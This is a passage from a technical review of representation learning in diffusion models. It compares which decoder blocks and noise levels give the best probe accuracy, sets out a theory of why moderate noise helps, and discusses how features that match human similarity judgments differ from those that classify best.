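Xiang and colleagues say the best features lie in the middle of the up-sampling stage. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where both U-Nets did best at the first decoder block that has a 16 × 16 grid. But on Tiny-ImageNet, DDPM did best at its second decoder block, which is still at the network's lowest resolution, so "early to middle decoder" would describe the results better.

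The accuracies were high for models trained only to remove noise. On CIFAR-10, EDM came close to a classifier trained with labels (96.3%). On Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy fell between those of two sizes of SimCLR network (48.8% and 53.5%). The 66.3% for DiT-XL/2 is less impressive than it looks, because the model was trained with labels from ImageNet, which includes Tiny-ImageNet. The figures are also slightly inflated, since Xiang and colleagues report the highest accuracy from each search.

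### How sharp is the peak?

A newer search shows that the choice of noise level can matter much less than the choice of block. Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained a U-Net from scratch on unlabelled microscope images of plankton, then probed it on 70 types of plankton. They compared 12 positions in the decoder, three at each of four resolutions. The table shows some of the test accuracies, in per cent:

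| Decoder position | Step 1 (s = 0.006) | Step 25 (s = 0.05) | Step 50 (s = 0.09) | Step 100 (s = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16, first block | 89.55 | 88.90 | 88.29 | 89.10 |
| 16 × 16, third block | 92.13 | 92.40 | 91.63 | 91.69 |
| 32 × 32, first block | 91.05 | 90.76 | 91.81 | 90.57 |
| 64 × 64, first block | 86.07 | 85.74 | 87.03 | 87.63 |
| 64 × 64, second block | 80.79 | 81.69 | 83.07 | 82.68 |

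Classification accuracy is highest at step 25 in the third 16 × 16 block, but it is only 0.27 points lower in the same block when the image is almost clean. The test set has at most 3,500 images, so this difference amounts to at most about nine images, and chance alone could produce it. Accuracy is more than ten points lower in the second 64 × 64 block than in the third 16 × 16 block. It also drops sharply at much higher noise.

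These step numbers come from a cosine schedule, which adds noise more slowly at first than DDPM's schedule. Step 25 here is therefore about as noisy as step 11 in DDPM, and the two best settings are nearly the same after this conversion.

On the larger ImageNet dataset, the best setting involves more noise. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) used classifiers that an earlier study had trained on features from ADM, a U-Net model that learned from ImageNet without labels. A linear probe reached 61.9% accuracy at block 24 and step 90. A small attention layer, which can combine the features in more complex ways, reached 74.3% at the same block and step 150. If ADM uses DDPM's schedule, these steps correspond to s = 0.30 and s = 0.52. If the block count starts at the encoder, block 24 is a little under a third of the way through the 18-block decoder.

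The best noise level also depends on whether the classifier needs to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. In Yagoda and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, using an attention layer at block 8, accuracy on normal images fell from 88% at step 10 to 73% at step 90. Over the same range, accuracy under one strong attack rose from 2% to 39%, presumably because the added noise masks some of the attacker's changes.

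The best noise level also depends on how the model was trained. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues trained one version of their model with equal weight on all noise levels and another with less weight on nearly clean images. Probe accuracy declined steadily as noise increased in the equal-weight version, while the other version lost less accuracy.

### Why a little noise could help

Noise destroys information, so it seems odd that a classifier should do better with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain this mathematically for a simplified kind of data. An image x of class k has two parts:

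```
x = U_k a + d * V_k e
```

U_k contains a small set of directions that belong to class k, and V_k contains the directions of all the other classes. The vectors a and e hold independent random numbers with a variance of 1. The U_k term identifies the class, while the V_k term adds weaker variation of size d, which represents details such as the background. For simplicity, Li and colleagues assume that all K classes are equally common and have the same number of directions, and that these directions are at right angles to each other.

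Now add noise of standard deviation s. If the denoiser knows the class, its best estimate shrinks each part according to how much of the noisy signal really comes from the image:

```
class part: multiply by 1 / (1 + s^2)
detail:     multiply by d^2 / (d^2 + s^2)
```

With d = 0.3, this gives:

| Noise s | Class part kept | Detail kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 3.0 |
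| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 9.1 |

The detail vanishes first because it starts out weaker than the class part. At s = 0.5, the denoiser keeps most of the class part and discards about three quarters of the detail, which makes the classes easier to separate.

More noise isn't always better, because the denoiser isn't given the class. It infers the probability of each class from the noisy image and averages its estimates for the classes, weighted by those probabilities. At high noise the probabilities become nearly equal, so the average mixes the directions of all the classes.

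Li and colleagues measure the quality of a representation as the energy (squared length) in the correct class's directions divided by the energy in the rest of the reconstruction. They derive the approximation

```
quality ≈ C / (K - 1) * [ (1 + (s^2/d^2) h(w+)) / (1 + (s^2/d^2) h(w-)) ]^2

h(w) = (1 - d^2) w + d^2
```

w+ is the average probability the denoiser assigns to the correct class, and w− is the average it assigns to each wrong class. C falls as noise increases but has little effect on the shape of the curve.

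With three classes and d = 0.3 again, the squared term is 1.2 at s = 0.1 and 9.1 at s = 0.5 if the denoiser gives the correct class a probability of 1. At s = 2, the term would be 83 with the same probability, but it drops to 2.8 if the correct class gets one half and the others one quarter each, and to 1 if all three are equally likely. Quality therefore rises with s until the denoiser can no longer identify the class, and then falls.

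### How well the theory fits

Li and colleagues trained a denoiser on artificial data that met their assumptions, with three classes and d = 0.2. Probe accuracy and their quality measure both rose and then fell as noise increased. They found the same pattern in EDM models on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using PCA to estimate the class directions from the features. The peak also remained in artificial data when they relaxed the simplifying assumptions about the classes.

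The theory matches the shape of the curves, but it doesn't predict where the peak should be for a given set of photographs. That would require knowing how strong the irrelevant detail is and how easily the classes blur into each other. The theory therefore can't explain why one model does best at s = 0.05 and another at s = 0.41.

Labels that depend on fine detail may tolerate less noise. *Diff-Feat* (Lan, Zheng and Yin, 2025) tested this on everyday photographs using DiT-XL/2. It trained probes to recognise either specific objects or broader groups of objects, and measured precision relative to each task's peak. At step 150 (s = 0.52), the probe for specific objects had fallen to 94.1% of its peak and the probe for broad groups to 97.3%. The probe for broad groups was still above 95% at step 200 (s = 0.72) but had fallen below 95% by step 300 (s = 1.23).

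*Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models* (Franzese, Martini and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different approach, treating generation as estimating hidden properties of an image from noisy measurements. In this account, a property with a local effect becomes informative only after the properties that affect the whole image are settled. For example, knowing the pattern on a wing is of little use while the picture could still be a bird or an aeroplane.

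Part of the benefit might not require a diffusion model. In *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025), the researchers trained linear classifiers directly on noised image embeddings, without a denoising network. With two classes, accuracy was highest just before the noise made the classes merge. The researchers think noise smooths away complicated structure and leaves a simpler boundary between the classes. It may also stop the classifier from relying on weak features, much as a penalty on large weights would. In Li and colleagues' theory, the improvement comes from the denoiser. Comparing probes on the noised input with probes on the network's activations would help separate the two effects.

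A noisy input is not always necessary. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) probed a modified denoising network using clean images, with the step number set to 10. Most grid searches change the noise and the step number together, so they can't show which of the two matters more.

### The peak disappears when a model memorises

A diffusion model trained on too few images may learn to reproduce them instead of learning what such images have in common. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of U-Net on 256 to 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. With many images, classification accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level. As the training set shrank, the peak faded until accuracy fell steadily as noise increased.

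The same change can happen during training. When trained on 4,096 images, the U-Net first produced new pictures, and its probe accuracy curve had a peak. Later it began to copy its training images, the peak disappeared, and its best accuracy declined. Li and colleagues propose using the shape of the curve as a warning sign of memorisation. The link is empirical, since their theory covers only a model that has learned the true distribution.

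The quality of the generated images is a less reliable warning sign. A common measure is FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. In Li and colleagues' experiments, FID and probe accuracy got worse together. But Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues found that an overtrained plankton model had a better FID than the version they selected, despite lower probe accuracy (88.12% versus 92.40%). They suggest that their real comparison images were so similar to the training images that memorisation could improve the score. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, DDPM's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 also started to fall after about 1,000 passes through the data, while its images kept improving.

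A diffusion model may not need to generate good images to learn good features. Xiang and colleagues trained a DDPM with 64 noise levels instead of 1,000. It could not generate meaningful images, but its best probe accuracy was less than three points lower. They suggest that the noised copies of an image work like the altered copies in contrastive training. The network has to recover the same image from all of them, which encourages it to represent what they share, and a few noise levels may be enough for that.

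### Why the early to middle decoder does well

Li and colleagues' theory can't explain why some blocks work better than others, because their model network has only one internal representation. They leave differences between layers to future work. The existing explanations for the decoder's advantage are more informal.

Xiang and colleagues assume that the network determines what the picture shows in its deeper layers, then gradually turns this into exact pixels. If so, the best place to read out the category should be after the content has been determined but before much of it has been turned into pixels. The plankton results fit this well. At step 1, accuracy rises from 89.55% to 92.13% within the 16 × 16 stage and falls from 86.07% to 74.95% within the 64 × 64 stage.

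Later decoder stages have fewer channels, from 512 at 16 × 16 down to 64 at the last resolution, which puts their probes at a disadvantage. Comparing blocks within a stage avoids this problem because they all have the same number of channels, so the 11-point drop in the 64 × 64 stage must have another cause. Self-attention is a possible alternative explanation for the rise in the 16 × 16 stage, since only the last block of that stage includes it.

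Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues give three reasons for preferring the decoder to the rest of the network:

- It combines local detail from the skip connections with information about the whole image.
- At moderate and high noise, corrupted input dominates the encoder.
- The bottleneck is good at coordinating the whole picture but tends to lose the small parts that distinguish similar species.

They probed only the decoder, so they didn't test these reasons. The argument about the encoder is also weak at their best setting, where the input is almost clean. The argument about the bottleneck fits Kim and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion, where Up 1's lead over the bottleneck was much larger for pet breeds than for broad categories.

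The readout method can change how much the choice of block matters. In Yagoda and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, linear probes did best around blocks 7 and 8 and clearly worse elsewhere, while readouts using attention layers gave more even results across blocks. Some of the weaker blocks may therefore encode the category in a form that a linear probe can't use.

Finding the best block doesn't always require labels. In each layer, Xiang and colleagues measured how close the representations of two noised copies of the same image were, and how evenly the representations of different images were spread out. They call the first property "alignment", but it is unrelated to human alignment. Layers that did well on both measures also tended to have high probe accuracy. They warn that this method may not work on more complex datasets.

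### Depth in transformers

A diffusion transformer keeps the same grid and number of channels in every block, so probes on different blocks are the same size. Accuracy still tends to peak partway through the network. In DiT-XL/2, Lan and colleagues found that block 12 of 28 was best across several datasets and noise levels, close to Xiang and colleagues' earlier finding of blocks 12 and 13. Because both teams used the same trained network, their agreement is strong evidence only about that model.

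Lan and colleagues also tested six versions of U-ViT, a transformer with long skip connections between its first and second halves. They used step 50 throughout:

| Training images | Blocks | Best block |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 10 |
| Faces, 64 pixels wide | 13 | 9 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels wide | 21 | 12 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels wide | 21 | 11 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels wide (larger model) | 29 | 16 |
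| ImageNet, 512 pixels wide (larger model) | 29 | 16 |

The paper calls this a "middle layer" phenomenon, though block 10 of 13 is well past the middle. In all six models, the best block is either the middle one or in the second half, where skip connections feed in earlier activations. These positions resemble the early to middle decoder of a U-Net.

Other transformers peak later. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, studied the Decoupled Diffusion Transformer (DDT), which has one group of blocks for representing the image and another for predicting the output. The groups are called encoder and decoder, but the encoder does not shrink the grid as a U-Net's does. Ji and colleagues also built a version called DDT-RFE, without the residual connections that add each encoder layer's input to its output. They trained both on ImageNet and probed all the encoder blocks:

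| Model | Best encoder block | Best t | Noise s | Accuracy | Accuracy at the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT, large | 15 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 59.6% | 51.8% |
| DDT-RFE, large | 8 of 12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 60.9% | 59.7% |
| DDT, extra large | 17 of 22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 61.8% | 57.1% |
| DDT-RFE, extra large | 9 of 14 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.4% | 61.3% |

These models mix image and noise along a straight line, as FLUX does, so s = t / (1 − t).

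In the standard version, accuracy drops by five to eight points between the best block and the end of the encoder, but without residual connections it drops by only about one point. Ji and colleagues explain that residual connections keep passing shallow detail into deeper blocks, which makes it harder to form abstract features. DDT-RFE instead adds up the activations from all encoder blocks at the end, so the decoder still gets the detail it needs.

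If noise helps by hiding irrelevant detail, as in Li and colleagues' theory, a network that discards more of the detail itself would need less noise. This could explain why DDT-RFE's best noise level is lower. Ji and colleagues don't test that idea, and residual connections are not the only difference between the versions. When they gave the standard large model a similar starting setup and a similar way of combining blocks, but kept its residual connections, its accuracy rose from 59.6% to 60.4%, nearly matching DDT-RFE's.

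The prediction target may matter even more for a network's depth profile. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) compared transformers that predict the clean image with ones that predict the velocity, the clean image minus the noise. Either target can be computed from the other given the noisy input, but a plain transformer that predicts velocity has to carry the exact noise through all its layers, whereas one that predicts the clean image can drop it early.

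When each patch is 16 pixels wide and contains 768 numbers, eight directions account for 90% of the variance in clean patches, whereas it takes 668 to account for the same share in velocity. Linear probes found much clearer category information in the transformer that predicted clean images than in the one that predicted velocity. This comparison is not very convincing by itself, because the velocity model had also failed to learn to generate good images (its FID was 139.83, against 10.19). Three other designs are more informative. They also predict velocity, but send the noisy pixels to the output along a separate path. They generated good images, and their main layers had much clearer category information than the plain velocity model.

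A U-Net's skip connections could have a similar effect, since they carry fine detail and noise directly to the late decoder blocks. This would explain why the category is easiest to read before those blocks, though Liang and colleagues did not probe a U-Net.

One result for DiT-XL doesn't fit the usual profile. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) clustered images from 20 ImageNet categories by the similarity of their averaged activations, without training a probe, and chose block 27 of 28, at 10% noise, based on how well the clusters matched the categories. Clustering, like cosine similarity, depends on whatever varies most in the activations, so the block with the clearest category clusters may not be the one where a probe separates the categories best.

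## Why human alignment and classification can favour different features

The features that best match human similarity judgments and those that work best for classification come from roughly the same part of the U-Net. Linhardt and colleagues noted that their most aligned blocks lie in the middle of the decoder, where Xiang and colleagues had found the best features for linear classification. There may therefore be little disagreement to explain, at least about which block is best.

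### How far apart the results are

The match is only approximate, because the two teams studied different networks. Xiang and colleagues mostly probed U-Nets that denoise the pixels of very small images, while Stable Diffusion denoises latents of much larger ones. "The middle of the decoder" covers several blocks in both kinds of network, so the best blocks in the two studies could be one or two positions apart and still fit that description. Working on latents may also make a difference. When Xiang and colleagues trained classifiers directly on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was 69.3% with pixels and 65.3% with latents. They also warn that the best combination of layer and noise may vary between settings.

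The pet-breed probes by Kim and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Up 1 did best there too, but in version 1.5 it beat the bottleneck by 18.6 points at recognising breeds and by only one point in odd-one-out accuracy. The bottleneck of this model is therefore almost as human-aligned as Up 1 but much worse for telling narrow categories apart. This contrast needs more explanation than any difference in how the blocks rank.

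The best noise levels may also differ slightly. Odd-one-out accuracy in Stable Diffusion is nearly flat between 5% and 30% noise. Under the model's standard schedule, this is s ≈ 0.2 to 0.8, where s is the strength of the noise relative to the image. The best linear probes in other diffusion models used s between 0.05 and 0.41. Alignment therefore seems to tolerate somewhat more noise, but the ranges overlap, and noise in latents is not directly comparable with noise in pixels. Linhardt and colleagues also did not test below 5% noise, so alignment could be just as high for a nearly clean image.

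Part of this difference could come from the choice of categories. Lan and colleagues found that probes for broad groups of objects lost less accuracy to noise than probes for specific objects, and most THINGS triplets compare broad categories.

Measuring human alignment and classification accuracy on the same activations would settle much of this. Linhardt and colleagues did not train classifiers, and Xiang and colleagues did not use human judgments. The THINGS database contains more than 26,000 photographs, about 14 for each object. Researchers could train a probe to name the object in each photograph from the model's activations, then calculate odd-one-out accuracy from the same activations.

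In other networks, the best layers for human alignment and classification can clearly differ, as they did in the softmax classifiers that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. The best layer for alignment also depends on the kind of human judgment. In earlier work they cite, people compared distorted versions of a single picture, and intermediate layers of small networks matched their judgments best. For odd-one-out choices, the last layers did best.

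The layers that agree best with people can also depend on architecture. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, agreement with people peaked in the final layer of every convolutional network tested, but in the middle layers of transformers trained on images with text. So even if alignment and classification are highest in the same layers of one U-Net, that is weak evidence about which layers to examine in a diffusion transformer.

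### An example with three objects

A small example shows how a representation can be perfect for classification and still disagree with people. Suppose a block has two channels, one for the background of the photograph and one for whether the object is alive:

| Object | Background | Animacy |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 1 |
| Cat | −5 | 1 |
| Hammer | 5 | −1 |

For example, the dog and the hammer might be photographed on grass and the cat on a sofa. A linear classifier can separate animals from tools without error by giving the background a weight of 0 and the animacy channel a weight of 1.

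Cosine similarity has no such weights. Background dominates it because the numbers in that channel are larger:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | After multiplying background by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and hammer | 0.92 | −0.6 |
| Dog and cat | −0.92 | 0.6 |
| Cat and hammer | −1 | −1 |

With the original numbers, the cat is the odd one out, whereas most people would pick the hammer. Shrinking the background channel makes the hammer the odd one out without changing the classifier's accuracy.

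Features can also align well with human judgments but classify poorly. Suppose a block gives every dog the same vector, (0.5, 1). The odd one out in "dog, cat, hammer" still matches people's choice, but no classifier could use that vector to tell a beagle from a boxer. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be a mild case of this, since it does nearly as well as Up 1 on broad comparisons but much worse on breeds.

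### Large differences that a classifier can ignore

Much in Stable Diffusion's activations could act like the background channel, including the high-norm patches in Up 1. Affine probing can shrink such directions, and it raises odd-one-out accuracy considerably. Badly scaled directions could therefore explain much of why classifiers do well with these activations while cosine similarity does poorly.

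Differences in scale can't fully explain the gaps between blocks. If all blocks contained the same information at different scales, probing should bring their scores close together, but the pattern across blocks stays much the same. The number of channels isn't the only reason either, since Mid still trails Up 1 in version 2.1, where both have the same number. The best probed score is still about 11 points below the ceiling, so some of the information people use is either missing from that block or not available to a linear transformation.

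In the softmax classifiers, probing usually reversed the ranking of the last two layers, as expected if the earlier layer held more information in a form that was harder to use. Stable Diffusion shows no such reversal at low to moderate noise.

Affine probing can also do much more than rescaling, because a full matrix can mix any channel with any other, so its gains are an upper limit on what rescaling could achieve. Avitan and Golan also fitted a restricted version with a single weight per channel. Applying this version to each U-Net block would test the scaling explanation more directly, although it would miss an irrelevant direction spread over many channels. It would also rearrange the block less, so its score would better reflect the block's original similarities.

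### Separating categories and ordering them

Classification places few demands on how categories relate to each other. Imagine a network that gives each kind of object its own channel:

- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- cat: (0, 1, 0)
- hammer: (0, 0, 1)

A classifier can name all three perfectly, but every pair has a cosine similarity of 0, so there is no odd one out. Rescaling the channels would leave these similarities at 0. A full linear transformation fitted to human judgments about dog and cat could move dog towards cat, but those judgments would not determine where to place a new object with its own channel.

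Real vision models show a less extreme version of this. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected a set of odd-one-out judgments called Levels. Its triplets compare broadly different categories, compare objects within one category, or test where a category's boundary lies. The table shows how often pretrained models agreed with the majority of participants. Random guessing would give 33.3% agreement.

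| Triplets | Agreement with people | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.09% to 57.38% | 61.92% |
| Within one category | 46.04% to 62.92% | 65.92% |
| Category boundary, classifiers and image-text models | 81.96% to 93.67% | 89.21% |

The human reference scores measure how well people agree with each other. A model can exceed them because its answers are compared with the majority's answers, which are more predictable than a single person's.

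An image classifier scored lowest on broad categories, barely better than guessing. In its representation, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. This need not harm classification as long as lizards and plants remain separable, but it causes errors when the task is to decide whether a lizard belongs with a fish or a fern.

This seems to be the best-supported reason for alignment and classification to differ, but the evidence comes from other kinds of model. The argument applies indirectly to Stable Diffusion, which was never trained to separate labelled categories and so was not rewarded for pushing them apart in this way. High probe accuracy at Up 1 shows only that categories are separable there, and gives almost no information about whether dogs are nearer to cats or to hammers.

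The contrast between pet-breed and odd-one-out accuracy arises partly because distinguishing about 37 breeds requires detecting many small differences within two kinds of animal, differences that the odd-one-out test on THINGS hardly ever uses.

### What noise removes

In the theory by Li and colleagues, noise helps classification because the denoiser suppresses an image's weak components in the directions of other classes before it suppresses the component in the direction of the image's own class. Moderate noise might favour classification over alignment if it also hides details that people use.

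The theory treats these weak components as irrelevant, but in real images they could be part of what makes a dog resemble a cat. Suppose that three channels stand for dog, cat and hammer:

- dog: (1, 0.3, 0)
- cat: (0.3, 1, 0)
- hammer: (0, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity between the dog and the cat is 0.55. With noise of s = 0.5 and weak components of size 0.3, the denoiser in the theory keeps 80% of each object's own component and 26% of the rest. This lowers the similarity to 0.20, which helps a classifier because the two animals are now further apart.

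The hammer is still the odd one out because its similarity to both animals is 0. The order would change only if random differences between photographs exceeded the remaining 0.20. So noise can weaken the relations between categories considerably before it affects odd-one-out accuracy.

The measurements in Stable Diffusion give little reason to think that moderate noise removes much of the information people use to judge similarity, since odd-one-out accuracy at Up 1 and most of the VICE dimensions are largely preserved. Li and colleagues' theory can't predict the noise level at which alignment should start to decline, because it assumes that all classes are orthogonal, which means no two classes are more alike than any other two.

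Text prompts can create a larger but artificial difference. When the prompt is the object's name, the most aligned block at 90% noise is in the encoder instead of the decoder. The classification studies that located the best blocks did not supply the name, which would have let a probe get the answer from the prompt. Comparing the two sets of results would make alignment and classification seem to favour different blocks, even though the difference comes from supplying the name only in the alignment test.

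### Classifying with the whole diffusion model

A diffusion model can also classify images without a probe. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Imagen, a text-to-image model that denoises pixels, and compared the answers with those of people. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add noise to the test image.
2. Let the model restore the image once for every possible category, using the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the category's name.
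3. Measure the squared difference between each restoration and the original.
4. Repeat this with other noise levels and other draws of noise, then choose the category with the lowest average error.

In symbols, the score of category k is

```
score(k) = average over t and e of  w_t * || x - x_theta(x_t, prompt k, t) ||^2

w_t = exp(-7t)
```

Here x is the original image (or its latent, for Stable Diffusion), x_theta is the restored version, and t runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The weight w_t is 0.50 at t = 0.1 and 0.03 at t = 0.5, so errors at low noise count most.

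The human answers came from 90 people who completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory. The images came from 17 sets designed to be difficult, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Jaini and colleagues compared people and models in three ways.

The first was accuracy. Another was shape bias, which they measured with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog covered in clocks. It is the share of "dog" answers among all answers that name either the dog or the clocks. Finally, error consistency measures whether a person and a model fail on the same images:

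```
error consistency = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of the images, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, their error consistency is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
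|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

People have an average shape bias of 96%, and both Stable Diffusion and Imagen come close. But Stable Diffusion's errors are no more human-like than CLIP's. Only Imagen's errors are notably more human-like, and even they are much less consistent with people's errors than two people's errors are with each other. Linhardt and colleagues mention diffusion models' human-like errors as a reason to expect aligned representations, but for Stable Diffusion this expectation rested mostly on shape bias.

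The two CLIP rows show that shape bias depends on how researchers obtain an answer as well as on the network. Both rows use the same network, but replacing one prompt with 80 lowers its shape bias by 23 points.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise caused the diffusion models' preference for shape, because it hides fine texture. In support of this, they found that adding noise during both training and testing raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78%. Across models, shape bias also correlated with accuracy on blurred images (0.59), which retain little texture.

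However, the same treatment lowered ResNet-50's accuracy and made its errors less like people's. A model can therefore come to rely more on shape, as people do, while becoming less human-like in other ways.

A diffusion model can have a shape bias of 93% and still have low odd-one-out accuracy. To classify a picture by denoising error, the model is given the name of every candidate category and only has to determine which one fits best. It doesn't have to determine whether a dog is more like a cat or a hammer, as it would in an odd-one-out task. The shape bias score also depends on the text encoder and all the U-Net blocks together, so it can't show that any single block is human-like.

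### What happens when models learn from human judgments

Researchers have trained several image encoders on human similarity judgments, and the effect on classification depends on the method, the judgments and the task. If human alignment and classification relied on the same features, this training should also make the encoders better classifiers.

The simplest approach is the linear fit used in affine probing, which Linhardt and colleagues call a "naive transform". *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises earlier findings that such transformations make models worse at other tasks. The gLocal method avoids this by aligning the overall arrangement of images with human judgments while preserving the relations between close neighbours. It maintained or slightly improved performance on other tasks.

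In principle, an invertible linear transformation should do no harm, because a linear classifier can undo it:

```
u · r = (u W^-1) · (W r)
```

In practice, fitting to human choices may shrink a direction almost to zero. If it multiplied the background channel in the earlier example by 0.001, a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes would need weights 1,000 times larger than before, which the usual penalty on large weights would discourage.

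Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, AligNet. They first fitted a large vision model to the THINGS judgments, which brought its odd-one-out accuracy to 61.7%. They then used this "teacher" to label new triplets of ImageNet photographs, which gave them far more training data than they could have collected from people. They fine-tuned other models on these triplets to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each possible choice.

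After fine-tuning, agreement with people on broad categories rose to between 65.70% and 68.56%, and lizards moved closer to other animals in the models' representations. The models also classified images better in most tests. With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

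The three-object example suggests why alignment could help most when labels are scarce. Suppose that a classifier sees only the cat, labelled "animal", and the hammer, labelled "tool". It then has to classify the dog by which of the two is closer:

| Distance from the dog | Original background | Background multiplied by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| To the cat | 10 | 1 |
| To the hammer | 2 | 2 |

With the original numbers, the classifier with two labelled examples classifies the dog as a tool. It cannot learn that background is irrelevant, because the two examples differ in both background and animacy. After the background numbers are shrunk, it classifies the dog correctly. A classifier with thousands of labelled examples could have learned to ignore the background, so it would gain much less from the shrinking. Most linear probes of diffusion models have that many examples, so their accuracy may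 be a poor measure of human alignment.

Human judgments of visual similarity affect models differently from judgments of object category. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, models fine-tuned on human comparisons of similar images got better at counting objects, finding a particular item in a collection and segmenting images. Classification benefits less reliably, and fine-tuning on NIGHTS, the dataset of these comparisons, has mostly lowered accuracy on standard datasets of natural photographs. This is plausible because two images with the same pose and colours can show different species.

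The order of training may also matter. Hu, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, used NIGHTS at the start instead of the end. They trained the image encoder of a CLIP model on the human choices first, with the loss

```
loss = max(0, 0.05 - (distance to rejected image - distance to chosen image))
```

The loss is zero once the image that people chose is at least 0.05 closer to the reference than the other image. Hu and colleagues then trained the model on captioned images in the usual way. They report improvements across 29 classification benchmarks and two retrieval benchmarks, without any further training for those tasks. This later training on captioned images may let the model keep what is useful from the human judgments and relearn distinctions that the judgments had blurred.

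Even among encoders, different kinds of agreement with people can vary separately. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that agreement on broad categories correlated strongly with how interpretable the models were to people, but agreement on fine visual similarity did not. Interpretability also did not correlate with performance on other tasks, although six models are too few to rule out a correlation.

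Researchers could use the same kind of training to test the link directly in a diffusion model. They could fine-tune Stable Diffusion until similarities at Up 1 matched human judgments more closely, then train new probes on that block for pet breeds and broad categories. If accuracy rose for broad categories and fell for breeds, that would be strong evidence that human alignment and classification favour different features within the same block.
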